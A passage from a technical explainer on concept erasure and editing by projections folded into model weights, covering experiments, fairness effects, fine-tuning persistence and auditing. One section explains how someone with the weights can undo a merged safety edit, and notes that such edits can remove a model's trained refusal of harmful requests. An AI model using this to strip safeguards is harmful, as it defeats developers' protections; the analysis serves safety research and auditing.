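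They tested the method by erasing ten kinds of object, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from FLUX, a newer image generator. They measured how often a classifier recognised the erased object and how much its accuracy fell on the other nine.

| Model and method | Erased object recognised, % | Drop for other objects, points |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, double projections | 0.8 | 2.4 |
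| FLUX, UCE | 23.9 | 2.2 |
| FLUX, double projections | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Double projections did better than UCE on both measures in both models and took only a few seconds. The two methods were closer on artistic styles. On average, recognition of the erased style fell to 11.7% with double projections and 14.5% with UCE, while recognition of other styles fell by 0.5 and 1.1 points, respectively.

The constraint guarantees no change for the listed concepts, yet accuracy on other objects still fell. Zhang and colleagues explain that the vectors entering the edited layer differ from the ones they protected, because the text encoder adds information about each word's position and its attention layers mix the words together. They avoided this in FLUX by editing the embedding layer, which comes before these operations. Accuracy dropped less there, which fits their explanation, and UCE's drop also shrank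 when they applied it to the same layer. But FLUX is a different model, so a fair test would compare the two placements within one network.

### Replacing one concept with another

A folded edit can also replace one concept with another, such as by making an image generator draw a motorcycle whenever the prompt asks for a horse. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) extended LEACE to this problem in *MidSteer*. They looked for the affine map that changes the representation least while meeting a new condition on the representation's covariance with the concept.

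The first version, LEACE-Switch, changes the covariance from Cov(x,z) to −Cov(x,z). The solution is 2P − I, where P is LEACE's projection. It moves each representation twice as far as LEACE does, past the point where the concept disappears. In the CV screener, the folded weights are (−1, 2). A rank-one edit with the target v\* = −1 gives the same weights because the original response to the gender direction was 1.

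Reversing the sign swaps the concepts in both directions, so requests for motorcycles produce horses. The full method, MidSteer, instead requires the covariance with the first concept to become what the covariance with the second one used to be. Let s₁ and s₂ be the original covariances with "horse" and "motorcycle". For centred data, the map is

x + (s₂ − s₁)·s₁ᵀΣ⁻¹x/(s₁ᵀΣ⁻¹s₁).

Folding the MidSteer map into a linear layer gives the rank-one edit derived above, with d = s₁ and v\* = Ws₂. The layer then produces the output for the horse direction that it used to produce for the motorcycle direction. Unlike the wheel edit, MidSteer computes its directions from covariances with labels, using 1,000 examples for each concept and 50,000 to estimate Σ. If s₂ is zero, the map reduces to LEACE.

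Gaintseva and colleagues tested the switch from horses to motorcycles in the image generator SDXL. They scored how well each image matched the words "horse" and "motorcycle".

| Method | Horse prompts: "horse" score | Horse prompts: "motorcycle" score | Motorcycle prompts: "motorcycle" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.0 | 49.1 | 70.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 70.7 |

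Both methods turned horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer left requests for motorcycles unaffected. Under the formula, a representation moves in proportion to its horse score, s₁ᵀΣ⁻¹x, so motorcycles stay as they are only if their horse score is close to zero. Two concepts that overlap after whitening would be harder to switch in only one direction.

The researchers also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in the language model Llama 2 7B Chat. MidSteer lowered the average toxicity of responses to harmful prompts from 0.371 to 0.281, compared with 0.346 for LEACE-Switch, but helpfulness, the intended replacement, stayed at 0.117. In SDXL, replacing violence with peace worked better, lowering the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0 and raising the peace score from 71.8 to 94.0.

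These three MidSteer results come from applying the edit at five times the strength that satisfies the covariance condition. The proof that MidSteer makes the smallest change applies only at a strength of one, so it doesn't cover the settings that worked best. The edit can be folded into the weights at any strength, because multiplying it by a constant leaves it affine. The constant then becomes part of the stored weights, so changing it means folding again from the original weights.

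## How long does a correction in the weights last?

A projection folded into a layer's weights lasts until someone changes those weights. It applies to every new input and is included in every copy of the weights. But further training can undo it in a few steps, and someone who has the weights can often restore the concept deliberately.

### New inputs and new copies

A run-time projection is easier to lose than a folded one, since someone can export the weights without the code that applies it.

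People often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which does little harm to the correction. If we scale s = Cov(x,z) to unit length, rounding the folded weights typically gives each output a response to s about as large as the rounding error in one weight. Combining two models by averaging their weights does more harm, because the average of WP and the original W keeps half of the original response to s.

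A folded layer applies the same operation to every input, but that operation may no longer hide gender when the applicants change. Suppose an employer fits SAL, LEACE or SPLICE to data in which three-quarters of the women are nurses and three-quarters of the men are surgeons. All three methods leave only multiples of x₂, on which women and men both average zero. The employer then receives equal numbers of applications from female nurses, male nurses, female surgeons and male surgeons. If the average CV in each of these four groups stays the same, women now average −2/3 on x₂ and men average 2/3. With the same normal distributions as before, a screener that labels every CV with a positive x₂ as a nurse's would label 40% of the women and 60% of the men as nurses, although half of each are nurses.

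TC-LEACE works better after this change. It replaces both coordinates with (x₁ + x₂)/2, and among the new applicants, women and men both average zero on this value. The directions it removes depend on the average CV in each group, not on each group's size.

### What a training step does to the folded weights

Suppose the employer fine-tunes the screener on new data. Let e be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If the loss is half the squared error, e is the prediction minus the true label.

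If the projection remains a separate step that training doesn't change, the layer computes W(Px). Training can change W to any other matrix W′, but the layer's response to s, W′Ps, is still zero because Ps is zero.

If the projection is part of the weights, the layer computes Mx, where M starts as WP. Nothing now stands between the layer and the unprojected x. A gradient step with step size η gives

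M′ = M − ηE[exᵀ].

Since Ms was zero, the new response to s is

M′s = −ηE[e·sᵀx].

This is also the new covariance between the layer's output and gender. It stays at zero only if the errors are uncorrelated with sᵀx. The errors are usually correlated with it, because the coordinate that the projection deleted normally contains information useful for the task, whether or not it is about gender.

In the running example, the weights start at (0, ½), which gives the best prediction of profession once LEACE has removed the gender direction. The first weight equals the covariance of the score with gender, so this covariance starts at zero. With a step size of 0.1, one training step on the original CVs changes the weights to (0.05, 0.5). The first weight reaches 0.24 after ten steps and 0.30 after twenty. The weights approach (1/3, 1/3), the same as those of a screener trained without erasure, so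 training eventually undoes the whole correction. If the projection had remained a separate step, the same training would have changed nothing, because (0, ½) was already optimal for the projected CVs.

Freezing the folded matrix isn't always enough to prevent this. A common way to fine-tune large models is to leave W unchanged and train a low-rank matrix that is added to it. The added matrix also receives the unprojected x, so it can restore the response to s that the projection removed.

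One can instead keep the projection separate during training and fold it in at the end, or fold it in a second time after training. In the example, folding LEACE into (1/3, 1/3) gives (0, ½) again. But this works only if s is still the right direction to delete, which depends on the earlier layers.

### When earlier layers change

A projection removes the direction along which the two groups' averages differed when it was fitted. If further training changes the earlier layers, the averages may come to differ along another direction, which the projection does not remove.

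The gradient favours such directions. With respect to x, the gradient of the loss is PᵀWᵀe, and

sᵀPᵀWᵀe = (Ps)ᵀWᵀe = 0.

The gradient is therefore always at right angles to s. The projection deletes any information stored along s, so storing it there can't lower the loss, and training pushes the representations only in directions that affect the output.

Linear guardedness can create pressure to encode gender again during fine-tuning, because it makes the average score equal for women and men. If a larger share of women than men are nurses in the fine-tuning data, the scores are too low for women on average and too high for men, and gradient descent reduces these errors by moving the two groups' representations apart. With the weights (0, ½) and the original mix of applicants, a step of size η would raise women's average x₂ by η/4 and lower men's by the same amount if every representation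 could move freely. Real layers share their weights across all inputs, so they can't move each representation separately, but the pressure is in the same direction.

The table summarises when the layer's output keeps its zero covariance with the concept, assuming that the population stays the same.

| Part of the network that trains | Separate, frozen projection | Folded projection |
|---|---|---|
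| Only layers after the edited one | Stays zero | Stays zero |
| The edited layer | Stays zero | Can return |
| Layers before the projection | Can return | Can return |

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the same warning about projections inserted into image classifiers. They say the layers before the projection must stay frozen during fine-tuning, or the network may learn a representation in which the unwanted feature no longer lies along the deleted direction.

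Eid and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect evidence that directions move during training. A linear probe could predict sex slightly better when they refitted LEACE during training than when they fitted it once to the finished network. But they trained that network from scratch, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a concept would return in a large model during a short fine-tuning run. We can't get that speed from the algebra alone either, because it depends on the step size, the number of steps and how much the concept helps with the new task.

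### Can anyone disable a merged projection?

Chen and colleagues claim that merging a projection into an image generator's weights removes a concept in a way that "cannot be disabled after deployment". They contrast this with safety filters, which a user can switch off by deleting a module, and argue that their edit is hard to bypass even for someone with full access to the parameters.

The claim is right in a limited sense. If M is the merged matrix and s is a deleted direction, then M(x + αs) = Mx for any number α, so a user who can only write prompts can't bring the concept back by moving the text vector along that direction. No one can calculate the original weights from the merged ones alone, because many different matrices W give the same product WP.

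A user with full access to the parameters can undo the edit. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model that Chen and colleagues edited, are public, so the user can copy the old matrices back. Even without them, the user can train the model, and the gradient argument applies whether or not they mean to restore the concept. The projection also changes only how the cross-attention layers process the prompt. The parts of the network that generate brushstrokes and objects are still there, so training only has to restore their connection to the prompt.

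Someone with the edited weights may also be able to work out what was removed. The merged matrix sends a deleted direction to zero, and standard linear algebra can find such directions. Many cross-attention layers receive the same text vectors, so if all of their matrices send the same direction to zero, that is unlikely to be a coincidence. An auditor could use this to confirm that the edit is present, and someone who wants to reverse the edit could use the same information.

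In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) permanently delete a concept by setting weights to zero. They suggest that the deletion may leave structural traces, such as unusually small values for certain inputs, that could help someone recover the concept. They leave open whether a practical attack is possible.

Merging a projection into the weights therefore protects against a casual user better than a filter does, but it doesn't stop someone who can edit or train the model. The same kind of edit can also remove behaviour that developers want to keep, such as a model's trained refusal of harmful requests.

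### Keeping the projection as a separate layer

The most developed example of a projection that stays outside the weights comes from image classifiers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) presents methods for correcting classifiers that rely on accidental features of their training images. This is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. One of the methods, Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), inserts a projection as an extra layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

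Suppose that some X-rays carry a hospital marker. P-ClArC takes the representations of images from one task class, some with the marker and some without, and finds a unit vector v that points from the unmarked images to the marked ones. It then replaces each representation x with

x − vvᵀ(x − m),

where m is the average representation of the unmarked images. Every image ends up with the same component along v as the average unmarked image.

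This is an orthogonal projection with an offset, so one could fold it into a linear layer directly after it. Using images from a single class keeps v from picking up the difference between diagnoses. The original method took v from the weights of a linear classifier, and later versions take it from the covariance between the representation and the marker. With the covariance, P-ClArC applies SAL's formula within one task class and adds a constant.

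In the CV screener, P-ClArC removes the same direction as TC-LEACE, so the original score x₁ + x₂ doesn't change. As with TC-LEACE, a linear classifier can still predict gender from profession.

P-ClArC doesn't always need further training. If the marker appears in only one class during training, a biased classifier and an ideal one may make the same decisions about unmarked images, in which case making every image look unmarked is enough. If the marker appears in both classes, the biased classifier may also be wrong about unmarked images, and the later layers need fine-tuning.

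### Damage to useful features

P-ClArC assumes that no other feature shares the unwanted feature's direction, v. As *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) explains, all other features must then lie at right angles to v, so images without the artefact shouldn't vary along v. If they do, the projection removes that variation and any information it contained.

To test how well the estimated direction v matches the real one, the researchers measured how adding an artefact to images changed a ResNet-18's representations. They then calculated the cosine similarity between this change and v, where 1 means the directions are identical.

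| How v was estimated | Green box in bird images: covariance | Classifier weights | Reflection in skin images: covariance | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training images | 0.563 | 0.042 | 0.469 | 0.328 |
| Matched pairs of images | 0.824 | 0.101 | 0.617 | 0.343 |

The covariance gave a much better direction than the classifier's weights, especially for the green box. This fits the earlier comparison between SAL and INLP, since a classifier's weights may point away from a feature to cancel noise. Matched pairs helped too, but even the best cosine, 0.824, corresponds to an angle of about 35°. Part of the mismatch may come from the test itself, because the green box sometimes covers a bird's beak, so adding the box can also remove the beak.

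Even with a perfect estimate of v, a projection can do damage, because a feature that is misleading for one class can be essential for another. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises horses by the striped hurdles in the background. A projection that removes stripes would correct this fault but make it harder to tell a zebra from a horse.

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) found a feature shared by two classes in a classifier trained on ten kinds of object. The feature responded to towers, and both churches and old-fashioned petrol pumps activated it. Reducing its influence on the output lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left accuracy on churches almost unchanged, probably because the classifier could recognise churches in other ways. The edit also slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws, which have no obvious connection with towers. An edit aimed at one class can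 therefore affect others in ways that are hard to predict from the feature's name.

### Correcting only some inputs

Bareeva and colleagues' solution, reactive correction, applies P-ClArC only when a chosen condition holds. The network first processes the image as usual. If the condition holds, the later layers run again on the projected representation. Otherwise, the network keeps its first prediction.

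The correction could be applied only when the network predicts a class associated with the artefact. The horse classifier would then remove stripes only from images it had first classified as horses. The correction could also be applied only when a separate classifier detects the artefact in the image. More detailed conditions use an estimate of how much the artefact contributed to the prediction, or leave the decision to an expert.

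A single matrix generally cannot remove the artefact from the images that contain it and leave all other images unchanged. An affine map that leaves every image without the artefact unchanged must leave everything unchanged, including the artefact, unless those images' representations all lie in a lower-dimensional flat subset of the space. A reactive correction must therefore keep the original weights for the inputs it doesn't correct, along with a component that selects between the corrected and uncorrected paths. Anyone who removes that component gets the uncorrected model back.

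Bareeva and colleagues tested reactive correction on artificial bird images and on ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs with artefacts such as plasters, marks from a skin marker and reflections. They report that reactive correction did less harm than applying P-ClArC to every image and still kept reliance on the artefacts low.

Reactive correction depends on the condition that triggers it. If a detector misses a faint reflection, the image gets no correction, whereas ordinary P-ClArC would have edited it. Using the predicted class as the condition avoids the need for a detector, but the prediction comes from the biased model. Reactive correction also suits concepts that some inputs lack, such as a plaster in a photograph, better than it suits gender in CVs, because there is no "gender-free" CV to leave unedited.

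### How well P-ClArC works with little data

Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC under conditions that would be hard for any correction method. They trained most of their classifiers on 800 images and chose settings using another 200 validation images. In at least one class, a misleading feature matched the label in 98% of images, so the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images.

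Two of the datasets were medical. Camelyon17 contains images of healthy tissue and breast cancer metastases from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. The other has 1,507 images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. A model may use follicle size as a shortcut to tell the stages apart, but the correct feature is the number of cell layers.

For each dataset, the researchers inserted the projection, fine-tuned the later layers, and chose the settings with the best average accuracy over the four combinations of label and misleading feature. The table shows the results when they used the true labels of the misleading feature. "Both" means the feature was strongly associated with both classes, and "one" means it was balanced within one class.

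| Dataset and misleading feature | Average group accuracy, %: before, after | Worst-group accuracy, %: before, after | Best worst-group accuracy of five methods, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares, background brightness (both) | 51.1, 78.6 | 1.8, 37.3 | 88.3 |
| CelebA hair colour, gender (both) | 72.7, 74.4 | 38.2, 38.8 | 55.8 |
| CelebA hair colour, gender (one) | 76.2, 77.1 | 40.6, 55.8 | 67.9 |
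| Camelyon17, hospital (both) | 55.3, 72.1 | 9.2, 62.6 | 68.7 |
| Camelyon17, hospital (one) | 75.4, 81.5 | 42.1, 65.3 | 75.6 |
| Follicles, size | 72.5, 76.6 | 48.1, 66.7 | 70.8 |

P-ClArC improved average group accuracy on every dataset, with large gains on the hospital data and much smaller ones for gender in CelebA. Eight examples are probably too few to estimate the direction for gender well, because gender affects many parts of a face.

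Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent method overall. It generates altered images, has an expert label them and adds the useful ones to the training data. In these experiments, a model trained on unbiased data replaced the expert. Someone correcting a classifier usually doesn't have such a model, so the method would need many hours of human work. P-ClArC needed only labels for the misleading feature.

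The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the projection. Fine-tuning could also have helped, particularly since the researchers stopped it when average group accuracy was highest. Running the same fine-tuning without the projection would separate the two effects. P-ClArC also remained a separate layer throughout, so the gains provide no evidence that a projection folded into the weights would survive the same fine-tuning.

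Choosing the settings was also difficult because, with two validation images in a group, getting one more right raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. On the version of the CelebA task where gender was associated with one class, a projection after the first layer did better on the validation images, but one after the sixth would have done better on the test images. On the follicles, a classifier's weights did better on the validation images, but using the covariance direction instead would have raised average group accuracy on the test images from 76.6% to 81.1%. The follicle test set has only about 150 images, so this gain is itself uncertain.

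Delzer and Bender also repeated some of the tests with labels made by grouping images according to which parts the classifier relied on. Average group accuracy still improved in all five cases that they could test. But on the Camelyon17 version where the hospital was associated with one class, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 32.2%, a drop that the average alone would not have shown. The new labels there were right for only 64.5% to 71.3% of the images in the two groups of healthy tissue.

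### Reversing and checking an edit

Removing a run-time projection restores the original network. A folded projection is reversible only for someone who kept the right information, although that need not be a full copy of the model. For a binary concept, LEACE has the form P = I − suᵀ, so

W = WP + (Ws)uᵀ.

A developer who stores the vectors Ws and u can undo the edit exactly, apart from rounding. If the folding also changed the bias, the developer needs to store the old bias too.

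An edit written into the weights can work as well at first as one applied at run time. Flovik edited the last layer of a ResNet-18 to suppress the feature most strongly associated with churches, then compared this with using the same feature to change the representation at run time. Both reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other classes. Flovik's edit rescales weights instead of folding in a projection, but it involves the same choice between a permanent edit and a run-time one. He prefers permanent edits because they add no computation at run time and suit cases where people need to verify a fixed model.

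Fraser and Wielopolski found a larger difference in small networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and reconstruct it. During training, they used a few labels to tie red to the first number. They then either projected out that number's direction at run time or set the weights leading into and out of it to zero.

| Increase in mean squared error | Red | Cyan | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|
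| Run-time projection | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Weights set to zero | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Weights set to zero, after training that kept other colours away from red's direction | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Zeroing the weights also destroyed cyan, which is red's opposite and probably used negative values of the same number. The paper's projection formula would remove negative values too, so it is odd that cyan survived the run-time edit. That edit probably acted only on positive values. If so, it was a conditional edit, and its advantage came from the condition, not from leaving the weights unchanged. These figures also come from the most selective models among 60 training runs, so a typical network might show more side effects.

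An auditor checking a run-time projection can read the matrix and compare the model's behaviour with and without it, but must also confirm that the deployed system applies it. If the projection has been folded into the weights, the auditor can check the weights file. The product of the layer's weights and s should be almost zero, and computing it takes one matrix-vector multiplication if the developer has published s. The auditor can't tell from the file alone which concept s represents or what data was used to estimate it.

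After any fine-tuning, the auditor should repeat this check and re-estimate Cov(x,z) on new labelled inputs. If the weights still send the old s to zero but the new covariance points in a different direction, the edit is intact but no longer erases the concept, which a check of the weights alone would miss. If the earlier layers have changed, the developer needs to fit a new projection, so they need to keep collecting concept labels for as long as the model trains.

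Doing this takes little time for a single projection. In Delzer and Bender's tests, computing the covariance direction took seconds, even on an ordinary processor, and fine-tuning the later layers usually took one or two minutes. They spent most of the effort finding the best place for the projection, because they had to try the possible layers. Reactive correction also adds computation whenever it corrects an input, because that input needs a second pass through the later layers.
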